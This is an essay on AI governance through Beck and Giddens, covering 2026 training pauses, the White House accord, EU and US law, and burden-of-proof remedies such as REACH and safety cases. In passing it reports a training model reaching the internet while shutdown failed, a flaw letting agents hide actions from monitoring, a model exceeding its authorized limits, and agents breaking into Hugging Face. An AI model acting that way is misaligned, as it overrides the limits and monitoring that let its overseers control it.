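People in the AI industry often describe their situation much as Giddens described modernity. Shantanu Jain, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in July 2026 that companies and countries by default have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would be better off if AI arrived more slowly, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*.

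Giddens thought people could steer the juggernaut to some extent, so one company's pause would not refute him. Beck sometimes comes close to Giddens's view. He writes of genetic engineering that "no decision ever occurred", because nobody was in a position to ask whether it should begin, and he says that modern society has no control center. The two accounts differ most clearly over a company whose leaders want to stop. On Beck's account they can, because the decision is theirs, but if competition determines the course of development, they can stop only until their rivals catch up.

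Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both work at the same speed. If the company stops for two weeks, it keeps about five-sixths of its lead. If it stops for six months, it ends up three months behind. Its leaders can make the short stop without losing the lead, however fierce the competition is, so a short pause fits both accounts. A long pause would be much better evidence for choosing between them.

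The table lists the main decisions of 2026.

| Decision | Who made it | Under what authority | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: weaker promise to pause | Anthropic | Its own policy | The new promise depends on how far behind they are |
| July: letter on pacing AI | Employees and executives of several companies | None, since it was a request | Some companies welcomed it |
| August: two-week pause in some training | OpenAI | Its own policy and judgement | Anthropic also paused some training |
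| September: call to slow down together | Anthropic's chief executive | None outside Anthropic | OpenAI matched one commitment |
| September: 11-day pause in training | OpenAI | Its own judgement | No known matching pause |
| September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI | Its own tests | Google announced a new model |
| September: White House accord | The president and six companies | A voluntary agreement | All six signed, with no limit on pace |

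### A promise and a petition

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote the policy containing that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This condition fits the juggernaut account almost exactly, since a company that is level with its rivals keeps going. The change also supports Beck. Anthropic could withdraw a promise about public safety without anyone else's consent because the promise was company policy rather than a law passed by a parliament.

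In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and others signed later. The letter says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole field. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

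Beck's critical professionals usually challenge the people who run their organizations, but some of those people signed this letter. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Amodei can already slow down Anthropic's training, but he has no power over Google's, so it makes sense for him to ask a government for help if the competitive pressure is as strong as the signatories claim. However, the executives gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit their companies to anything.

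The companies responded differently. OpenAI agreed that it might be necessary to pace development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

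The letter is useful evidence that many people who build these systems don't see the current pace as simply their own choice, but weaker evidence that they couldn't choose otherwise. A thousand skilled employees who refused to work on a particular training run would have far more influence than a thousand who signed a letter, though each would risk losing their job.

### OpenAI stops and starts

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking.

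Nobody outside OpenAI ordered the pause. The company referred to its Preparedness Framework, a policy that it wrote and can revise, and said that it now needed an approach that went further. The new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and the company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. But the pause was partial, as other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later said that the largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

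It is unclear whether rivals followed OpenAI's pause or took advantage of it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that Meta was speeding up, but Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The similar timing doesn't show that Anthropic was following OpenAI, because it was also dealing with its own security breaches.

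OpenAI paused again after a model in training gained access to the internet on 20 September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that this pause lasted 11 days. The monitoring system raised the alarm, but the automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for more than two hours. A company with full authority to stop a training run can therefore still struggle to do so. OpenAI may soon rely on people even less, because it expects its models to do most of its security work, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

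OpenAI itself then decided that its protections were good enough to resume training on 1 October, while admitting that future models might find other gaps. The public learned of this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. This is close to Beck's medical example, because training had already been under way for three weeks before outsiders could discuss whether it should restart.

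The strongest evidence against a pure juggernaut is OpenAI's reported decision to shelve the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, said on 28 September that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later, so OpenAI was willing to give up a launch while a major rival went ahead. Commercial caution may explain part of this, since a model that ignores its instructions can drive away customers and attract lawsuits. A company can also keep developing a model after shelving its release.

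### Slowing down together

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

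OpenAI's response shows how far voluntary imitation went. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind a rival that refuses them, so it risks little by going first. But slowing down may do little for public safety if others continue at full speed. Amodei's distinction between what Anthropic would do alone and what it would do only with others is reasonable on the juggernaut account, but it did not change the pace of the industry.

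On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the process.

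The accord is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing method and creates no government auditor, and that the companies will meet among themselves to develop standards. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". None of the four measures limits how fast a company may train a more powerful model or sets conditions under which it must stop.

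In this arrangement, which Beck would have recognized, the state gives its approval, and the companies write the standards and hire the people who check them, much as the medical profession sets the standards by which a court judges doctors. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, to capture the technology's promise. This order comes close to what Beck warned politics was becoming, a "publicly financed advertising agency" for developments it did not control.

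The government did take some steps, however. In June the president had ordered a voluntary system under which officials would examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, the date by which its board committee "will aim to" meet.

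The accord counts against the claim that rivals can't coordinate, because six companies, several of them direct competitors, accepted the same commitments on the same day. They may have found this easy because the commitments are unlikely to change who is ahead. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord also leaves out the competitors that American companies most often cite as a reason to move fast.

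### What legislatures still decide

Parliaments have done more about AI than Beck's chapter would suggest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can also require the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

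American states have also acted. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed legislation too. California also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, a limited version of the right to criticism that Beck wanted. By passing this protection, the legislature strengthened subpolitics rather than losing power to it.

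Given these laws, Giddens would now have to qualify his claim that technological change is "completely outside the democratic system". But the European, Californian and New York laws mostly require a company to assess its own risks, report to the authorities and keep its published promises. Legislatures can influence how a company decides to train a model, but the company doesn't need their permission to train it. The Commission's power over sales in Europe is stronger, though it may come too late if the danger arises during training or while staff are using the model internally.

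Legislatures can also postpone their own rules, as the EU did in July 2026 when it delayed its duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies and regulators may need more time to prepare, so the delay doesn't prove that competition now decides the course of AI development. But software already in use in hiring or welfare offices will continue to spread before the rules apply, as IVF did while the commissions were writing their reports.

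Courts could go further than any of these laws. Florida has asked for OpenAI's new models to be made conditional on independently approved safety measures. If a judge granted that request, a public authority would decide whether a leading AI company could continue training models. For now, governments have more control over what companies must disclose than over what they build.

### How to tell who is steering

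Beck's account fits individual training runs and releases better. OpenAI's leaders chose when to pause, judged for themselves when it was safe to resume and gave up a launch they could have gone ahead with. The juggernaut account better fits the pace of the industry as a whole, which no company or government set in 2026. But much of the evidence for it is statements by people in the industry, who have some interest in believing they had no choice. Nobody tested those statements by ordering all the leading developers to stop.

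A binding halt would be the best test of whether people can steer AI development. The United States, China and the EU could, for example, ban the largest training runs for six months and let inspectors check the data centers. If companies obeyed and no rival elsewhere rushed ahead, that would show that people can steer development once governments agree to do so. If developers moved their work to other countries or trained in secret, and the governments dropped the ban to avoid losing ground, that would show that competition was stronger than the people trying to control it.

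A court order stopping only OpenAI's most advanced training for a year would show how much one company's decisions affect the course of AI. If rivals still produced equally capable models when OpenAI would have, its decisions had mattered little. If the whole field slowed down, perhaps because other companies had been copying OpenAI or trying to beat it, its leaders had more influence than they admitted.

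Researchers can gather evidence without waiting for either order. A company that is a year ahead and still trains at full speed can't plausibly blame its rivals, so a company's internal estimates of its lead would be valuable evidence. So would records of meetings where executives considered and rejected a longer pause. The accord may provide a smaller test in 2027 if, shortly before a competitor launches a new model, an auditor tells a company that its controls don't work. The company would then have to choose between delaying its own launch and explaining to its board why it didn't.

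## Would a reversed burden of proof restore responsibility?

When a company decides for itself that a product is safe enough to release, anyone who disagrees has to show that it is dangerous. Beck wanted the company to have to show that it is safe. On his account, producers often escape responsibility because nobody can prove what their products did, so it matters a great deal which side loses when proof is missing.

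In *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft*, Beck (1991) wrote that campaigners in environmental conflicts first have to convince everyone else that a danger exists. He thought West German campaigners had done this by the mid-1980s. After that, people agree that the seas are polluted but fight over who should be held responsible. Further alarming studies help little at that stage, because the rules protect the polluter. Beck thought even a modest change in liability law could have large effects, since it would apply everywhere and for a long time.

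Beck wanted to shift the burden of proof, in small and large steps, until firms and scientists had to justify themselves in public. He mentioned environmental laws in California as first steps, and may have meant Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. Under that law, a business that exposes people to a listed carcinogen without warning them has to show that the exposure poses no significant risk. Beck also wanted counter-experts and lay advocates on official committees, and he asked why companies could start field experiments or chemical production without insurance.

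Beck's precedent was the factory accident of the nineteenth century. If a machine tore off a worker's arm, the worker might have put his arm in the wrong place, the engineer might have designed the machine badly, or the owner might have speeded up the work. Beck says that the question of who was at fault never had one scientific answer, so people had to settle it through agreements and laws. Germany did so in 1884 with an insurance scheme in which employers paid for injuries regardless of fault.

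Beck had been more doubtful about this approach in *Risk Society*, where he described an ecological version of the welfare state that would insure people against illness from pollution without requiring victims to prove the cause. He warned that this system could produce too much bureaucracy and give scientists too much authority, and he put more trust in protected criticism from inside the professions. In a 2008 lecture, he called changing the rules of proof "a truly Herculean task".

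Japan had already reversed part of the burden of proof. Beck praised the Japanese judges who accepted statistical evidence, and he recommended agreements in which firms recognize the damage they do to a region and pay for it, as some Japanese firms had done. In the best-known air pollution case, a court in the petrochemical city of Yokkaichi held six companies jointly liable in 1972 for residents' lung diseases. The next year, parliament passed a law that let patients with certain diseases in designated districts claim compensation without showing whose smoke had harmed them. Factories paid most of the cost through a charge on their sulphur emissions. The scheme stopped accepting new air pollution patients in 1988.

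### Who loses when nobody knows

People who want to reverse the burden of proof may have very different rules in mind. Under **proof before sale**, a company must give an authority evidence about its product before selling it. Under **presumed causation**, a court assumes the product caused the harm unless the company shows otherwise. Under **strict liability**, a company pays for harm its product caused even if the company was careful.

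Suppose 1,000 carpenters use a new wood preservative for ten years and 30 of them develop a lung disease. Without the preservative, 20 would have developed it. Nobody can tell which ten illnesses the preservative caused. Each illness costs the patient €100,000, so the company has caused €1 million of harm.

| Rule | What has to happen | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Patients must show that the company was careless and that the product made them ill | All 30 patients, since each has only a one-in-three chance of being a victim |
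| Strict liability | Patients need not show carelessness but must still show the cause | All 30 patients, for the same reason |
| Presumed causation | The company must show that something else caused each illness | The company, which pays €3 million |
| Proof before sale | The company must test the product first | The company, and customers who have to wait |

In this example, strict liability alone changes nothing, which explains Beck's annoyance with Germany's genetic engineering act. The act imposed liability without fault, but he complained that it left the injured to prove their case. It did contain a narrow presumption. Once a victim had shown that a modified organism caused the damage, the court would presume that the genetic modification was the cause.

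Under Germany's Environmental Liability Act, which took effect in January 1991, courts would presume that a factory had caused the damage if it was capable of doing so. But the presumption lapsed if the operator had run the plant properly and met its permit conditions. It therefore helped people harmed by a malfunction but did little for those harmed by a plant working as planned.

Presumed causation makes the company in the example pay three times what it owes. A court could avoid this by awarding every patient a third of their loss, €1 million in all. The company would then pay the right amount, but the ten real victims would get too little and the other 20 patients would get money for an illness the product did not cause. The method also depends on someone having counted the carpenters. It belongs in civil claims, because presuming the cause in a criminal trial like the one over the Altenstadt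 glassworks would mean punishing people without proof that they caused the harm.

### No data, no market

The European Union has tried requiring proof before sale on a large scale with its chemicals regulation, REACH, which took effect in June 2007. Before that, companies could keep selling about 100,000 substances already on the market in 1981 without testing them, while newer substances needed tests. Governments had to investigate the older substances. In the 1990s they chose 141 for priority assessment, and more than a decade later they had still not finished.

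Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. This rule is titled "No data, no market". The registration must identify the substance, describe its uses and hazards, and explain how to handle it safely. REACH requires more tests at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and from 10 tonnes the company must also assess the risks to people and the environment. Companies that sell the same substance normally register together and share the cost.

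Registration does not mean that the agency has found the substance safe. For some of the most worrying chemicals, companies need specific authorization, which requires them to show either that they can adequately control the risk or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. For other substances, the authorities must still establish an unacceptable risk before restricting sales. The EU therefore reversed the burden of supplying data much more fully than the burden of proving safety.

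In 2018 the agency checked 286 registrations and found important safety information missing in about three-quarters of them. It had concentrated on substances it was already concerned about, so the share among all registrations was probably lower. But German federal agencies screened registrations for the chemicals sold in the largest quantities and reported in 2015 that more than half failed to meet at least one requirement.

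For years, a company could get a registration number for a weak file because software alone checked whether every section had something in it. Agency staff began checking files by hand in 2016. The regulation originally required the agency to examine at least 5% of files in depth, and in 2020 the European Commission raised the minimum to 20%. The agency had reached about that share by the end of 2023.

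When the agency finds a gap, it orders the company to supply the missing data by a deadline, which can be years away if the data require a long animal study. The company can usually keep selling in the meantime, an advantage Beck's polluters also had. Still, REACH produced files on more than 20,000 substances. Officials now know which companies owe a missing test, whereas before 2007 they would have had to do much of the work themselves.

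### Europe's presumptions about AI

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that already imposed strict liability but required victims to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims still have to prove their case, but courts can help them in several ways.

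Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a man a dangerous overdose. If he presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes a defect if the pump did not meet a safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

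The most important presumption for AI concerns complexity. If the man finds it excessively difficult, even after disclosure, to show what went wrong inside the system, he has to show only that a defect, or the link between the defect and his injury, is likely. The manufacturer then has to rebut it. Beck wanted something close to this for people who could not trace their illness to one chimney.

In most cases, a manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. This would have worried Beck, because the defence can leave victims of manufactured risks to bear the loss.

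The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover a job applicant's rejection by biased software. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped with such claims. If a claimant showed that a developer or user of AI had broken a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. National laws against discrimination still apply, but applicants do not have the help the proposal would have given them in getting evidence from employers and software companies.

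### Safety cases and audits

AI developers could also be required to prove safety before sale with a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Researchers have proposed them for advanced AI, and OpenAI made its own proposal in September 2026.

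In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out several arguments that such a file might contain. A developer could argue that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even without them. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but developers can no longer make it once their systems become capable enough, for example if a model is dangerously good at hacking. They then need one of the other arguments.

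OpenAI applied a similar standard to itself in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aimed to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", where alignment means that a model does what its developers intend. If the law required a safety case, a regulator would decide whether that evidence was enough.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft shortly before. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many of the listed hazards unresolved. He concluded that the document had missed the danger that destroyed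 the aircraft.

A 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The frontier AI law that the state adopted in 2025 does not require independent audits. It requires the largest developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

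Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen candidates with hiring software to have a recent independent audit of it for bias and to publish a summary. Researchers who looked at 391 employers found 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Beck would have put this discretion among the relations of definition, because it largely lets employers decide whether they have to prove anything.

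### Can anyone prove that a product is safe?

No amount of testing can show that a product will never do harm. If a developer runs an AI agent 3,000 times and it never escapes its test environment, the developer can be about 95% confident that it escapes less than once in 1,000 runs. If customers run it a million times a day, that result is still compatible with hundreds of escapes daily. The 95% figure also assumes that customers use the agent much as the testers did.

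Real use can reveal new kinds of failure that tests before deployment did not capture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such failures in a model that the company had trained to work on tasks for a long time and had given to its own staff for limited use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access.

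However, a law need not require certainty. Drug companies can't prove that a medicine is harmless either, so regulators decide how much evidence is enough, approve the drug for certain patients and keep watching for side effects. An AI regulator could allow a small release first and a larger one after some months without serious trouble. Liability could then cover the failures that the tests missed. Tests can't determine how much risk to accept, so the regulator would still have to make that political decision.

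The **precautionary principle** holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a serious danger, and strong versions require the producer to prove safety first. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that these strong versions forbid every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. For instance, a country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, and a slow drug regulator protects some patients while others die waiting.

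Giddens had similar doubts because he thought nobody could calculate the balance of benefits and dangers in advance. But he also gave an example of the harm that waiting for proof can do. In the 1980s, several continental countries acted against acid rain, while Britain cited the lack of conclusive evidence as a reason to do nothing.

The disagreement depends on how likely a disaster is, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an AI system would save 1,000 lives a year, and a safety review would delay it for two years, so that 2,000 people die who would have been saved. The system might also cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people, and the review has an even chance of preventing it. If the probability of the disaster is 10%, the review saves 5,000 lives on average and is worth the delay. If it is 1%, the review saves 500 and is not. At 4%, the review saves as many lives as the delay loses,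 and with a manufactured risk nobody may know whether the true probability is above or below that.

Sunstein accepts that in such a situation governments should sometimes guard against the worst case, particularly when the harm would be catastrophic. His criticism therefore applies much more strongly to holding back a translation program than to reviewing systems that might kill thousands of people. Von den Daele (2005), in *Wie geht die Gesellschaft mit Risiken um*, distinguishes precaution as a legal principle from its use as a means of political control over innovation. Opponents of a technology could use it this way by demanding proof they know nobody can supply. Stating in advance what evidence would be enough makes this harder.

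Giddens preferred a milder duty, in which firms think through a product's whole life before they release it. He mentioned the Brent Spar, a floating oil store that Shell had built without properly working out how to dispose of it. Shell planned to sink it in the Atlantic in 1995, until Greenpeace activists occupied it and motorists boycotted Shell's petrol stations. Greenpeace later apologized for greatly overestimating the oil on board, so the critics' evidence needed checking too. An AI developer with the same duty would have to explain before releasing a model how it could withdraw it, including copies that customers had already downloaded.

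### The company holds the evidence

If producers have to supply the proof, they also choose the tests, pay the testers and know which results they left out. This can produce unreliable proof, as the weak REACH files and the Nimrod safety case both show. The new EU directive partly addresses this problem, because a manufacturer that withholds evidence may lose the case. A manufacturer then benefits from hiding a bad result only if revealing it would be worse than losing.

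However, a company can't disclose records it never kept. Legislators can address this by requiring logs, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, and by letting courts count missing logs against the company. They could also have a public body choose the auditor and make the developer pay, since an auditor who depends on the developer for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. Beck's protection for employees who criticize their employer would also help, since an engineer may know about a test that nobody recorded.

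### Which harms the remedy could reach

Reversing the burden of proof should work best when an identifiable product injures an identifiable person, as with the insulin pump. It could also work for biased hiring or lending, since an employer can test its own software much more easily than one rejected applicant can. That would require the presumption the EU gave up, or audit rules that employers can't opt out of.

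A rule that applied only before sale would have come too late for the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The EU directive would not have helped either, because it compensates people rather than companies and covers only products that have been placed on the market or put into service. To cover such cases, a regulator would have to ask for evidence before a company trains or tests a dangerous model. REACH is little help as a precedent because it exempts much scientific research.

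For catastrophic risks, requiring proof of safety beforehand matters far more than presuming liability afterwards. A company worth €50 billion that causes €500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, even if a court presumes it liable, and after human extinction there would be no court.

Reversing the burden of proof is weakest against structural AI risk. If people slowly lose their influence over the economy to automation, an examiner could inspect every product involved and find each one safe. Liability would work no better, for the reasons Buddeberg takes from Young. Competition law offers a partial model, because officials can block a merger for its effect on a market even if neither company has done anything wrong. They could similarly examine the effects of a whole industry adopting a technology.

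Japan's compensation law suggests a way to deal with harm that has already happened. Nobody had to prove which factory had made a patient ill, because factories paid in proportion to their emissions. A government could similarly charge AI companies in proportion to their revenue or computing power and use the money to support people who lose their jobs. But the Japanese scheme relied on doctors who could diagnose asthma and instruments that could measure sulphur. A government can count lost jobs, but it will struggle to tell which were lost because of AI. It also has no accepted way to measure people's loss of political influence, and money would be poor compensation for no longer having a say in how their country was run.
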